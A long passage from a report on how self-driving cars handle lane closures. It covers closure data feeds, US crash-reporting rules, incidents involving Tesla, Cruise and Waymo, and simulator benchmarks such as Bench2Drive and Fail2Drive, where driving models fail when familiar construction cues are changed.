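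Even an incomplete feed can help a car interpret what it senses. In the earlier example of a car comparing its sensors with its map, one stretch of road in 1,000 had changed, and a single sensor alarm was right only 9% of the time. If the feed also lists a closure where the alarm occurs, and such listings are right 80% of the time, the alarm is right 99.7% of the time. The car can then safely act on its first faint detection of a cone.

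Treating an unlisted road as clear is dangerous. If the feed lists four-fifths of all changed stretches, an alarm on an unlisted stretch of road is right only about 2% of the time. Software that uses this figure will be slower to respond when its sensors detect a closure that nobody reported. A cautious designer would make the car more sensitive to signs of a change on listed roads and leave its sensitivity unchanged on unlisted ones, where it would then raise as many false alarms as it would without the feed.

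A wrong listing can also do harm. If the record lists the right lane as closed but the crew has closed the left, a car that merges early will move into the lane that is about to end. Colorado has had to deal with mismatched directions of travel when combining its sources. Letting sensor data override the listing limits the damage, but then the car's safety again depends on recognising the cones. Even accurate advance notice does not guarantee a correct response, and a later section describes how Waymo's cars handled planned closures.

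### Who should supply the data

Road agencies bear most of the cost of a public feed, while private companies get some of the benefit. In January 2021 the federal government awarded one-time grants totaling $2.37 million, or about $182,000 each, to 13 projects in 13 states to set up feeds. The agencies do the continuing work of checking times, training contractors and fixing errors. Roadside radio equipment costs still more, and FHWA acknowledged that some local agencies may be unable to afford it. It suggested a cheaper option, a barcode on ordinary signs that is invisible to people but readable by a car's sensors. In a field test, cars could read such signs from 312 feet by day and 282 feet at night.

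The case for public spending is that human drivers benefit too. Colorado adopted the format partly to share closures with the public through the navigation app Waze, and Florida wanted to warn drivers well before they reached the first sign. The U.S. DOT Volpe Center cites an estimated 113,000 crashes and 850 deaths in US work zones in 2024, nearly all of which must have involved ordinary cars and trucks. An agency that approves closures already needs to know where they are, so part of the work of publishing them is reformatting data it has.

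Private fleets could help by reporting the closures they find. Kodiak describes sharing map updates within its own fleet and does not mention sharing them with road agencies or other companies. If every company shares updates only within its own fleet, each will discover an unlisted closure only when one of its own vehicles reaches it. Agencies can also buy observations. Bentley Systems told ITE that it was running pilots with New Mexico and North Carolina to detect lane closures in dashboard-camera images from other vehicles.

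The 2023 edition of the national traffic-control manual has a new part on automated vehicles, with sections on signs, markings, signals, work zones, rail crossings and cycle facilities, according to AASHTO Journal's *New Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices Issued*. California's draft of the work-zone section adds that radio messages about a work zone can supplement what vehicles' sensors detect. But agencies do not have to follow the new part's provisions, as TxDOT's *Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles* (2025) also states in the Texas edition, and the manual sets no standard for digital infrastructure.

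The federal exchange programme also relies on voluntary adoption. Two bills in Congress touched on the subject, but neither would create a general duty to publish. The U.S. Senate's *Work Zone Weather Integration Act of 2025* (2025) proposed a pilot programme to combine weather alerts with data on active work zones. ITS America's *Surface Transportation Reauthorization* (2026), a trade association's summary of a House bill, describes a new legal definition of "digital infrastructure" that includes data. In May 2026 that bill was still waiting for a vote of the full House.

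A state can impose a narrower duty through its construction contracts. Colorado told ITE that contractors report the status of their work to the traffic centre. Someone added a comment beside that answer asking whether this is required by contract, and no reply follows.

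## Since 2021: what crash and incident reports show

Outsiders who want to know how self-driving cars behave at lane closures depend mostly on reports that companies must file with regulators. Road-closure feeds show fleets where to expect closures, but they don't record what the cars did there. In the United States, California keeps one set of reports and the federal government keeps another. Regulators created both to catch unsafe test programmes and defective vehicles, not to study lane closures.

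### California's records

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required permits for testing self-driving cars on public roads since 2014. Under its testing rules, each company filed a yearly list of disengagements, which are moments when the software hands over control after detecting a failure or the test driver takes over for safety. The company briefly described the cause of each one and reported its total test miles. It had to report collisions on a separate form within ten days.

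Disengagement reports can include events that crash reports miss, such as a test driver grabbing the wheel as the car heads for the cones. But the count depends on how cautious the drivers are. Suppose two companies run identical software past the same 100 closures, and it merges late but safely at 25 of them and would hit the cones at 5 more. If one company's drivers take over whenever the car is late to merge, they will do so 30 times, while drivers at the other who wait until a collision is close will do so 5 times. The disengagement rules also applied only to testing, and a commercial robotaxi has no driver on board to take over.

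Collision reports depend less on a driver's judgement, but there are few of them. Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025), in *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, list earlier studies that each used between 11 and 1,193 Californian reports. One of these, by Alambeigi and colleagues, grouped 114 crashes by the wording of their descriptions. The most common kinds were rear-end collisions at intersections and crashes in which the driver had started to take over. The Californian database had no formal entries for weather, lighting and road conditions until 2018, so earlier reports often lack this information.

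### The federal reporting order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the federal regulator of vehicle safety and can order recalls. In June 2021 it issued Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance. It has amended the order three times. According to the lawyers Walters and Watkins (2023), the April 2023 amendment introduced a five-day deadline for reporting less serious crashes and changed the definition of an "engaged" system.

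The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025, and runs until April 2028. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* reports that NHTSA has also announced plans for a permanent rule, but gives an earlier expiry date of April 2026.

The order requires reports only from the manufacturers, developers and operators that NHTSA names in it, not from car owners, dealers or road agencies. It covers a crash if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company still has to report a crash even if the software handed back control a second before impact.

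NHTSA defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car can be involved in a crash without touching anything if its driving contributed to a crash between others. The table applies the 2025 rules to five invented events at a lane closure. Unless stated otherwise, nobody is hurt, no air bag deploys and no vehicle needs towing.

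| Event | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| The car enters the closed lane and touches nothing | No report | No report |
| The car breaks one cone | Monthly report | No report |
| The car stops at the taper and another hits it from behind, causing $3,000 of damage | Monthly report | No report |
| The car hits a barrier and needs a tow truck | Report within five days | No report |
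| The car hits a parked work truck and an air bag deploys | Report within five days | Report within five days |

The first event is an incursion, in which a vehicle enters a lane, ramp or work zone that is closed to traffic. If a driverless car went through a gap in the cones at 60 mph, drove past a crew and left without hitting anything, its operator would not have to report it, but the operator would have to report the car breaking a cone at walking pace. The federal data can therefore omit dangerous failures in which the car happened to hit nothing.

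NHTSA can still investigate such a case. The order states that the agency will consider information about incidents without a crash, but someone has to bring them to its attention first. *AVOID* (2023), a data set of automated-vehicle incidents, supplements the federal and California reports with news and social media. These sources could add some incursions, but a robotaxi at a closure in central San Francisco is far more likely to appear in a video than a private car on a rural highway at night.

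### How the form records a work zone

The federal form has a "Roadway Description" field. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), which explains the fields under the 2023 version of the order, lists possible values including "Work Zone", "Traffic Incident", "Missing / Degraded Markings" and "No Unusual Conditions". A work zone is an area where signs, signals or other indicators identify construction, maintenance or utility work. "Missing / Degraded Markings" applies only outside work zones.

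These values do not match the problems a car has to solve. Cones around an earlier crash would probably come under "Traffic Incident", even if the car had to merge exactly as it would at roadworks. A permanent lane drop with fresh paint has no unusual conditions, and neither does a road whose new layout is finished but missing from the car's map. "Work Zone", meanwhile, includes jobs on the shoulder that leave every lane open. Iowa's transport department uses more specific codes in its own crash data, with separate entries for a lane closure, a lane switch or crossover, and work on the shoulder or median.

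The description of what happened could fill in the missing detail, but a company may ask NHTSA to keep parts of it confidential. The company may also ask NHTSA to keep confidential whether the car was inside its operating domain. At a closure, that information would help show whether the company had expected the software to handle the site.

The work-zone entry is probably least reliable in crash reports for driver-assistance systems. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that a carmaker may learn through a car's data link that an air bag deployed, but not what the road conditions were. The company must report the information it has, but does not have to investigate further. Under the 2025 order, it must update a five-day report if it later receives important new information about any of nine listed items. The road description is not one of them, so a company that later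 learns there were traffic cones at the site has to add this only if it materially changes a listed item, such as the written account.

Some carmakers don't hear about a crash for weeks. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* notes that Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later. Ford learned of another, in Philadelphia, when federal investigators contacted it after a month. Tesla receives crash data directly from its cars, so it may report the most driver-assistance crashes partly because it knows about more of them.

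### What researchers have counted

*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) covers 1,493 crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which an automated driving system had been engaged in the 30 seconds before the crash. Wiacek and other NHTSA analysts read the reports and sorted them by type. Of the 1,437 crashes involving cars and other light vehicles, 31% were rear-end collisions, and in 97% of these another vehicle hit the automated one. In about 60% of the crashes with the system engaged, the automated vehicle was standing still.

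This pattern is partly due to where the cars drove. The average speed limit was 30 mph, which suggests that most of the driving took place on city streets, where cars often stop. The pattern also means that a failure at a lane closure could be hard to find in the data. If an automated car stops in front of a taper because it can't find a gap and another driver runs into it, the crash is counted with hundreds of others in which someone hit a stationary car. The analysts recorded why the automated car had stopped or slowed, using categories such as red lights, traffic jams and stop signs, but they had none for lane closures.

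About 10% of the light-vehicle crashes (144) were forward impacts involving no other moving vehicle. Of these, 111 involved a stationary object or something else that was not a person, an animal or a parked vehicle. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, lists fallen debris, speed bumps, chains and automatic gate arms among the objects, but has no separate category for cones and barricades. In one report, a car hit a chain that closed off part of a parking lot.

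Neither NHTSA analysis gives a number or share for work zones, and neither covers Level 2 crashes. Palit and colleagues included both kinds of system and kept the road description in their data, which ran to July 2024. After removing duplicates, they had 2,380 reports. They used a program to divide these into four groups of similar crashes, then searched each group for conditions that often occurred together.

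Three of the groups were mainly Teslas using Level 2 assistance on highways. The fourth was mainly Level 4 vehicles on roads with an average speed limit of 28 mph. Work zones do not appear in the leading patterns that Palit and colleagues published for any group, while "No Unusual Conditions" appears often.

This does not show that work-zone crashes were negligible, because the method could miss rare but repeated failures. It discarded any pattern found in fewer than 5% of the crashes in a group. In a group of 595, the average size, a pattern had to occur in at least 30 crashes, so the program would not have reported 25 cars hitting cones at night.

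Even the total number of crashes depends on how researchers select the reports. In *Driving with Influence*, Astle and Haus (2026) extracted 715 records for automated systems and 657 for driver assistance from the federal data as of August 2025. Their total for automated systems is less than half of Wiacek's. A count of work-zone crashes would need clear rules for handling duplicates, earlier versions of the order and reports that list the road description as unknown.

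### Crashes without miles

Even a perfect count would not show how dangerous closures are for a given system, because the count has to be compared with a measure such as the number of miles driven through work zones. NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. Light-vehicle crashes in Wiacek's data rose from 148 in 2022 to 495 in 2024, but driverless services were also expanding, so the increase does not show that the cars drove less safely.

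A fleet's total mileage isn't enough either. In this invented example, Fleet A routinely drives through work zones and Fleet B avoids most of them.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Work-zone crashes | 12 | 4 |
| Miles on all roads | 40 million | 20 million |
| Miles in work zones | 2 million | 200,000 |
| Work-zone crashes per million miles on all roads | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Work-zone crashes per million miles in work zones | 6 | 20 |

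Fleet B has fewer work-zone crashes than the other fleet, both in total and per mile driven overall. But per mile driven in work zones, it crashes more than three times as often. A regulator who looked only at the first four rows would wrongly conclude that the other fleet handles work zones worse.

The last row is also uncertain because the numbers are small. If crashes occur independently, Fleet B's four crashes in 200,000 miles give a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 51 crashes per million miles. Fleet A's interval is about 3 to 10.5. The intervals overlap, and Fleet B would have to drive many more miles through work zones before anyone could be confident that its software was worse.

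The number of closures passed would be a better denominator than miles for failures to merge, because a closure requires a single merge at the taper whether it is half a mile or five miles long. Companies could estimate the number of closures by comparing their cars' routes with the closure feeds described earlier and with what the cars' sensors detected. They could then count incursions as well as crashes, which would give them more events. An outsider cannot do this without the routes.

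### How often human drivers fail

Human drivers, the obvious comparison for self-driving systems, have a poor record in work zones. Caltrans cites national estimates of 106,000 work-zone crashes in 2021, with 42,000 injuries and 956 deaths. Federal figures cited by Sahu and colleagues show 891 deaths in 2022, of which 742 were drivers or passengers rather than workers on foot.

The 850 work-zone deaths in 2024 occurred in 763 fatal crashes, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *ITS for Work Zone Safety* (2026). Deaths were about 6% lower than in 2023, but FHWA (2026) found that speeding and rear-end collisions were involved in a larger share of the fatal crashes. Between 2010 and 2024, fatal work-zone crashes increased by 46%, compared with 20% for fatal crashes on all roads. The number of work zones may also have grown, so the increase does not prove that driving through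 one has become more dangerous.

The figures for human drivers also have a denominator problem. Sahu and colleagues cite a federal rate of about one work-zone death per 4 billion vehicle-miles. At that rate, 891 deaths correspond to about 3.6 trillion miles, which is close to the distance Americans drive in a year on all roads. The rate is therefore work-zone deaths divided by all driving, most of which takes place outside work zones. Comparing it with a robotaxi's crashes per mile inside work zones would make human drivers look far safer than they are.

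There is even less data on people who drive into closed lanes. Caltrans describes such intrusions as a growing concern because of the harm they do to workers. In a survey by AGC (2026), a trade association of construction companies, and the software company HCSS, 60% of highway contractors reported at least one vehicle crashing into their work zones in the past year. Nearly a third reported five or more such crashes, according to ACP's *Contractors Report Growing Dangers in Work Zones* (2026). These are percentages of companies, and a company with more sites has more chances of a crash. The figures also leave out drivers who entered a closed lane and left without hitting anything.

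Automated cars that obey the speed limit can avoid some faults of human drivers, such as extreme speeding. Roads & Bridges' *Work Zone Crashes, Safety Efforts in Focus* reports Maryland figures showing 19 citations for driving through work zones at more than 130 mph. However, a person who misreads a closure usually makes that mistake alone, while every car running the same software may misread the same kind of closure.

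### Teslas at emergency scenes

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after identifying 11 crashes since January 2018 at scenes where emergency crews were already at work. Each Tesla approached with Autopilot or adaptive cruise control engaged and hit one or more vehicles at the scene. Most of the crashes happened after dark. Crews had marked the scenes with measures such as flashing lights, flares, cones and an illuminated arrow board.

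By June 2022 the agency was examining 16 such crashes. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before the first impact. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene an average of about 8 seconds before impact, roughly the time it takes to drive the length of a freeway taper. A driver watching the road would usually have had time to brake, but not if they waited for Autopilot to hand back control.

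NHTSA then widened the investigation and reviewed 956 reported crashes of many kinds. It concluded that Tesla's checks on driver attention were too weak for a system with Autopilot's capabilities. Foreseeable misuse by the driver appeared to have played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars in December 2023 and added warnings and restrictions through a software update. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, but opened another into whether the update was sufficient.

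The recall addressed driver attention and did not require Autopilot to recognise a coned-off lane. Drivers still had to catch the software's errors, as in the 2018 Mountain View crash. The case is also weak evidence of how often the software failed, because investigators started from crashes and did not count the scenes with cones that Teslas passed safely or where an attentive driver took over in time.

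### A Cruise car in wet concrete

On August 15, 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise drove into freshly poured concrete on Golden Gate Avenue in San Francisco and got stuck. Nobody was hurt. According to the city's public works department, cones marked off the site and workers with flags stood at each end of the block. The crew had to repair the surface.

A person would recognise this closure from several cues, including the workers and the wet concrete, which looks different from a finished road. A system that checks mainly for objects in its path can classify a flat, empty surface as free space. Cruise's public account did not establish whether the software failed to detect the cones, failed to connect them into a boundary, or recognised the closure and planned a path through it anyway, and each of these failures would need a different repair.

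The incident also shows that whether a mistake must be reported can depend on the circumstances. The car damaged the new road surface, but whether sinking into concrete counts as a "physical impact" with property is open to interpretation. If the concrete had already set, the car could have made the same mistake and driven through the site without a reportable incident.

### Waymo's chains and gates

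NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation into Waymo's automated driving system on May 13, 2024. It began with 22 reports, including collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles, and cases in which cars appeared to disobey traffic controls. The agency also mentioned cars that had entered construction zones. Some of this behaviour had caused no collision, so the investigation also covered events that companies did not have to report as crashes.

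The chain and gate collisions led to a recall a year later. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes 16 collisions, none of which caused an injury. NHTSA had asked about seven of them, which took place between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo told the agency about the other nine during the investigation, the last of which happened on December 11, 2024.

Like a row of cones, a chain or gate closes a road while leaving much of the space around it empty. Waymo attributed the collisions to how its system either detected the object or responded to the detection. This explanation doesn't show how many of the cars failed to detect the barrier and how many detected it but drove on.

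Waymo had identified the problem and was working on updates before the investigation began. It introduced the main fix on November 7, 2024, and had installed it on every car by December 26. The recall, which Waymo reported in May 2025, covered the older software on 1,212 vehicles. None had to go back to a workshop because they all had the new version by then. Waymo wrote that the update had "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions but gave no rate before or after. The last collision occurred while the fleet was still receiving the update, and the recall report does not include that car's software version.

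NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025 after reviewing Waymo's recalls and software changes. Waymo vehicles later drove into freeway work zones, which led to further recalls in 2026, described in a later section.

### A low crash rate and a recurring failure

Waymo argues that its cars are much safer overall than human drivers, and its published data support this for most kinds of injury crash on city streets. In a peer-reviewed study, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) analyzed 56.7 million miles driven without a human behind the wheel in four US cities up to January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from its federal reports and compared them with police-reported crashes involving human drivers in the same areas. They adjusted the human figures upward because people don't report every crash to the police, and also adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo drives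 most.

Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than the human benchmark, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. Waymo later published similar results over a longer distance, with roughly 90% fewer serious-injury crashes in 127 million miles up to September 2025.

The main weakness is that Waymo's own employees chose the methods. A study by the insurer Swiss Re provides only a partial check, because Waymo co-wrote it. Over 25.3 million miles, it found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers. Because the study used liability claims instead of police reports, it makes an error in the police benchmark a less likely explanation for Waymo's lower rates.

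Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon, has long argued that robotaxis have not driven far enough for anyone to compare their death rate with that of human drivers. US roads average about one death per 80 million miles. At that rate, 127 million miles would produce about 1.6 deaths, so a fleet could drive that far without a death by chance. This objection does not undermine the results for injuries, which are far more common.

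For lane closures, the larger problem is that the comparison measures injury rates, which exclude incursions without a crash and Waymo's 16 collisions with chains and gates, none of which injured anyone. The 2025 study also used surface streets, while tapers and merges are most demanding on freeways.

Even if every failure at a closure caused an injury, the problem could be hard to see in the overall crash rate. Suppose human drivers would have 400 injury crashes over a certain distance, one of them at a lane closure, and a robotaxi fleet has 80 over the same distance, five of them at closures. The fleet's overall rate is 80% lower than the human rate, but its rate at closures is five times as high. Eliminating the fleet's closure crashes would raise the overall reduction only from 80% to 81.25%.

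A city deciding whether to allow the service has good reason to care about the 320 crashes avoided. Road workers, however, face the risk at closures, and better driving at intersections does little to protect them. A company can usually address both concerns by fixing a recurring fault without withdrawing the cars that avoid the other crashes.

The particular defect also matters under US recall law. During the gate investigation, Waymo discussed with NHTSA how to evaluate the comparative risk of automated vehicles. Waymo still filed the recall, which it described as a way to meet its reporting obligations, even though the fault had injured nobody and Waymo had already fixed it.

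## Since 2023: simulator tests of closed and blocked lanes

Crash reports leave out the closures that a car passes safely, and no two closures in them are the same. In a simulator, researchers can test many models on the same closure, then remove a single sign or cone and repeat the test. Most of this research uses the CARLA simulator.

### Construction sites in CARLA

CARLA's developers run a public ranking of driving software called the Leaderboard. Version 2.0, from 2023, added 38 scenarios. According to *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024), these require a car to drive fast, leave the centre of its lane or deal with unexpected obstacles.

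In the standard construction scenario, a work site with a large warning sign and a row of cones blocks the car's lane. The car has to move into the next lane, pass the site and return. Traffic in the next lane goes the same way in one version and is oncoming in the other, where the car needs a gap long enough for the whole manoeuvre. Other scenarios block the lane with a parked car or a crash, or require the car to merge into moving traffic.

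*Bench2Drive* (Jia and colleagues, 2024) turned these scenarios into a test with 220 routes, five for each of 44 types of situation. Each route contains one scenario and is about 150 metres long, according to *Expand-and-Prune* (2026), which uses the benchmark. A failure is therefore easy to trace to its cause. Ten of the 220 routes have a construction site.

A Bench2Drive route is 150 metres (490 feet) long, which is shorter than a freeway taper, and the warning signs for such a taper begin nearly a mile before it. The benchmark can therefore test whether a car gets round an obstruction that is already close, but not whether it would have used the signs to merge early.

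### How the scores work

Bench2Drive's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalty factors, and the factor for hitting a vehicle is 0.60. A car that hits one vehicle and finishes the route scores

100 × 0.60 = 60

With two such collisions, it scores 36. The success rate counts only routes that a car finishes in time without a collision or traffic violation, so both drives count as failures.

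The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose model A finishes ten routes but hits one vehicle on each, while model B drives two routes perfectly and stops halfway at the cones on the other eight. Both have an average driving score of 60, but A's success rate is 0% and B's is 20%.

On long routes, a car can score higher by stopping early. After driving 60% of a route without a fault, it has 60 points. If it continues to the end and hits two vehicles on the way, its score drops to 36. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* proposed changing the metric for future contests.

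Bench2Drive's comfort score rewarded cars for standing still, so a car stuck at a lane closure would have gained comfort points for as long as it waited. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.97 between the score and the time a car spent stationary, across eight models. When they corrected the calculation and measured comfort per stretch of road instead of per second, the correlation fell to 0.06.

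### Merging and overtaking results

Researchers often break the success rate down by driving skill. *Judge, Then Drive* (2026) describes the "merging" group as covering joining moving traffic and getting through complex intersections, so its success rate doesn't measure lane drops alone. Construction sites belong to the "overtaking" group, along with parked cars and other obstructions in the lane.

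| Model | Merging | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 14.10% | 17.78% |
| VAD | 8.11% | 24.44% |
| Orion | 25.00% | 71.11% |
| SimLingo | 54.01% | 57.04% |
| CriticVLA | 61.28% | 76.30% |

UniAD and VAD are end-to-end networks from 2023. The other three, from 2025 and 2026, include language models. The CriticVLA figures come from *Judge, Then Drive*, which introduced that model, and the rest come from *Scene-Adaptive VLA* (2026). Published figures for the early models don't always agree. *MAPLE* (2026) gives UniAD only 8.9% for merging, though its figure for SimLingo matches.

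Even with that uncertainty, successful merging rose from roughly one route in ten to six in ten. Some of the remaining difficulty may be due to SimLingo's single front camera, which can't show a car coming up from behind in the next lane. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) reports that its model, BevAD, beat the best earlier merging score by 8.17 points, and attributes this to cameras covering all sides of the car.

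The best overtaking scores are close to 100%. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 97.77% for TFv6, a recent model that combines cameras with other sensors. One failure in 45 routes would produce that score. The paper's own method for choosing speeds raised the overtaking score of UniAD, a weaker model, by 31.1 points but lowered TFv6's to 77.78%.

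Early models such as UniAD and VAD output a path, which Bench2Drive's standard controller turns into steering. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that the controller often steered towards the next point on the planned route instead of following the model's path, so some of the driving credited to these models was the controller's. In some scenarios this happened in more than half of all frames. At a construction site, steering towards the route can cancel a swerve, because the route runs straight through the cones.

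They switched off the substitution and reran both models on ten routes. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76 and it no longer completed any route successfully, while VAD's score barely changed. A program that ignored all sensors and followed the route at a constant 5 metres per second had scored 48.57. Of the eight models they examined, only UniAD and VAD used this controller, so the fault does not explain later models' higher scores.

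### Training on the test scenarios

By 2026 the strongest models were nearly as good as PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that receives the true position of every object from the simulator. In the reruns by Aghajanzadeh and colleagues, TFv6 succeeded on 85.9% of Bench2Drive's routes and PDM-Lite on 91.2%.

These scores have a serious weakness, because the models were trained on the same kinds of scenario, built from the same small stock of objects. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) adds that some of the simulated towns also appeared in training, and compares Bench2Drive to a "training" benchmark. A test route may put the construction site on a different street, but the sign and cones look the same and are arranged the same way. A model that has memorised the arrangement can score as well as one that has learned to avoid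 whatever is in its lane.

interPlan, published in 2024, tests unusual situations in another way. It builds on nuPlan, which takes its traffic from real recordings but has few rare events, and adds safety-critical interactions. The planner works from a map and the positions of objects, with no camera images, so a failure points to the planning and not to the perception. As Gerstenecker and colleagues note, this also means that interPlan cannot test a model that drives from sensor data. Such a model might never recognise the cones in the first place.

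### Fail2Drive's matched routes

Fail2Drive, a paired-route test, measures how much of a model's success depends on having seen the scenario before. Gerstenecker and colleagues published it in April 2026. It has 100 pairs of routes in Town 13, a simulated area of 100 square kilometres with housing, industry and countryside. Both routes in a pair have the same road, traffic and destination, but one contains a standard CARLA scenario or an open road, and the other contains one of 17 new types of scenario. If a model completes the first route and fails the second, the new scenario is probably the reason.

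Developers may pretrain their models on real driving data or on general text and images, but may not train them on Fail2Drive's routes, scenarios or objects. Gerstenecker and colleagues ran seven learned models, and a rule-based program for comparison, three times each on every route.

| Model | What it receives | Success, familiar routes | Success, altered routes | Relative change | Harmonic mean, altered routes |
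|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% | 27.5 |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% | 33.9 |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% | 48.5 |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% | 61.5 |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% | 62.2 |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% | 67.5 |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% | 64.8 |
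| PDMLite-F2D (rules) | True object positions | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% | 94.6 |

The average drop of 22.8% among the seven learned models is relative. SimLingo, for example, fell 24.3 percentage points from 79.3, a relative drop of 30.6%.

The last column combines driving score (DS) and success rate (SR) in one number. *BLUE* (2026), which also uses the benchmark, writes out the formula:

HM = 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR)

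On the altered routes, SimLingo had a driving score of 71.7 and a success rate of 55.0. Their harmonic mean is 2 × 71.7 × 55.0 / 126.7, or 62.2, close to the ordinary average of 63.4. But the harmonic mean falls much faster than the average when one of the two scores is very low. A model that finishes every route but hits one vehicle on each has a driving score of 60, a success rate of 0 and a harmonic mean of 0. A harmonic mean of 0 therefore usually means that the model never finished a route without an infraction, though it may still have got past the obstacle.

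The size of the drop depended on what the car had to do. Among the four strongest models (HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0), the harmonic mean fell by an average of 7.2% when the car only had to slow down or stop for something that looked unfamiliar, such as an animal crossing in place of a pedestrian. It fell by 33.6% when the car had to steer round an unfamiliar obstacle, and by 53.6% when the right response was rare in the training data.

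### Removing the sign or the cones

One of the new classes removes or replaces some parts of the standard CARLA construction site. The site still blocks the lane, so the car has to go round it.

When the main warning sign was missing, TransFuser++'s harmonic mean fell from 33.15 to 0, and SimLingo's fell from 75.74 to 56.12. Gerstenecker and colleagues infer that TransFuser++, which has lidar, had learned to recognise the standard site by its pattern of laser returns. This is plausible, but SimLingo has no lidar and also differs in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. TransFuser++ seldom passed even the complete site without a fault.

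PlanT 2.0 failed in a different way. Its share of clean runs fell from 100% at the complete site to 0% when the cones were removed and the large warning sign was left in the lane. The simulator had given it the exact position of every object, so perception errors can't explain the failure.

Each of these results may rest on very few routes, because the 100 altered routes are spread over 17 classes, an average of about six per class, and this class covers several different alterations. The results are good evidence that a model can depend on one part of a site, but poor estimates of how often it would fail. The drop from 100 to 0 is still hard to attribute to chance, because each pair of routes differs only in the parts of the site.

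Real sites vary far more than this, so a driver who relies on one particular object will eventually meet a closure without it.

### Cones in the next lane

Fail2Drive also includes construction sites beside the car's lane or on the opposite side of the road, which the car should ignore.

PlanT 2.0 swerved as if the site were in its own lane. It did the same for a single mailbox on the centre line, about where a cone would stand at a standard site. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, who developed PlanT 2.0, had already found this sensitivity to cones in open-loop tests in 2025. The closed-loop test showed that the car would swerve in response. SimLingo slowed down and prepared to change lanes, but then usually carried on.

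Needless reactions lowered the models' scores only a little. Across all the routes where the car should have ignored something, TransFuser++ had a harmonic mean of 93.7, SimLingo 86.8 and PlanT 2.0 82.9. But a swerve into an empty lane breaks no rule and loses no points, and on a freeway the next lane is often occupied. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 also drove about 10% slower on these routes than on the matching ones without the distraction, and at a real closure the drivers behind would have to react to the lower speed.

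### Completely blocked roads

In another class, trucks, vans or hay bales block every lane. The car must stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes the obstacle. The CARLA scenarios used for training always leave a way round, so the models had no examples of waiting.

PlanT 2.0's harmonic mean fell by 69.5%, the largest drop among the four strongest models, even though it had the obstacles' exact positions. TransFuser++ had the smallest drop, 26.7%. In one failure, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road but planned to continue at full speed, and it hit the vehicle. It did not plan to stop because nothing in its training had connected a fully blocked road with stopping.

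A harder version puts a wall across the road, usually with a large photograph of a street printed on it. All four models' scores fell from nearly perfect to 0. In one case, SimLingo planned a path along the road in the photograph and described a car in the picture. Few drivers will ever meet such a wall, so a failure here is weak evidence about how the models would handle roadworks. The failure of TransFuser++ is more informative because it also drove on, even though its lidar measured a solid surface ahead.

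The winning car in the 2007 Urban Challenge handled blocked roads better in this respect because its programmers had written a rule for them. A learned model has such a fallback only if its training or its designers provide one. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that in unfamiliar situations the models mostly kept following the lane.

### Cues in place of free space

A car can use two rules to pass the standard construction site. One is to check for solid objects in its lane and steer towards free road. The other is to change lanes when it sees the familiar sign or cones. Every standard site contains both the obstruction and these cues, so the two rules lead to the same action in every training example. Training therefore can't favour the better rule, and the cues may be easier to learn. This is an example of the causal confusion described earlier.

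The rules lead to different actions when the cue appears without the obstruction, or the obstruction without the cue. A model that relies on cones will drive into a site without cones and swerve for cones that aren't in its way. PlanT 2.0 is the clearest case because it made both mistakes and was given the exact positions of objects, so it couldn't have failed to detect them.

Results were similar when researchers blocked the lane with large objects that CARLA's standard scenarios don't use. The four strongest models had harmonic means between 11 and 23. TransFuser++ drew no boxes around the objects, even though they were clearly visible in its lidar data. Many of the objects came from the same collection as CARLA's standard ones, so an unfamiliar visual style probably doesn't explain the failures.

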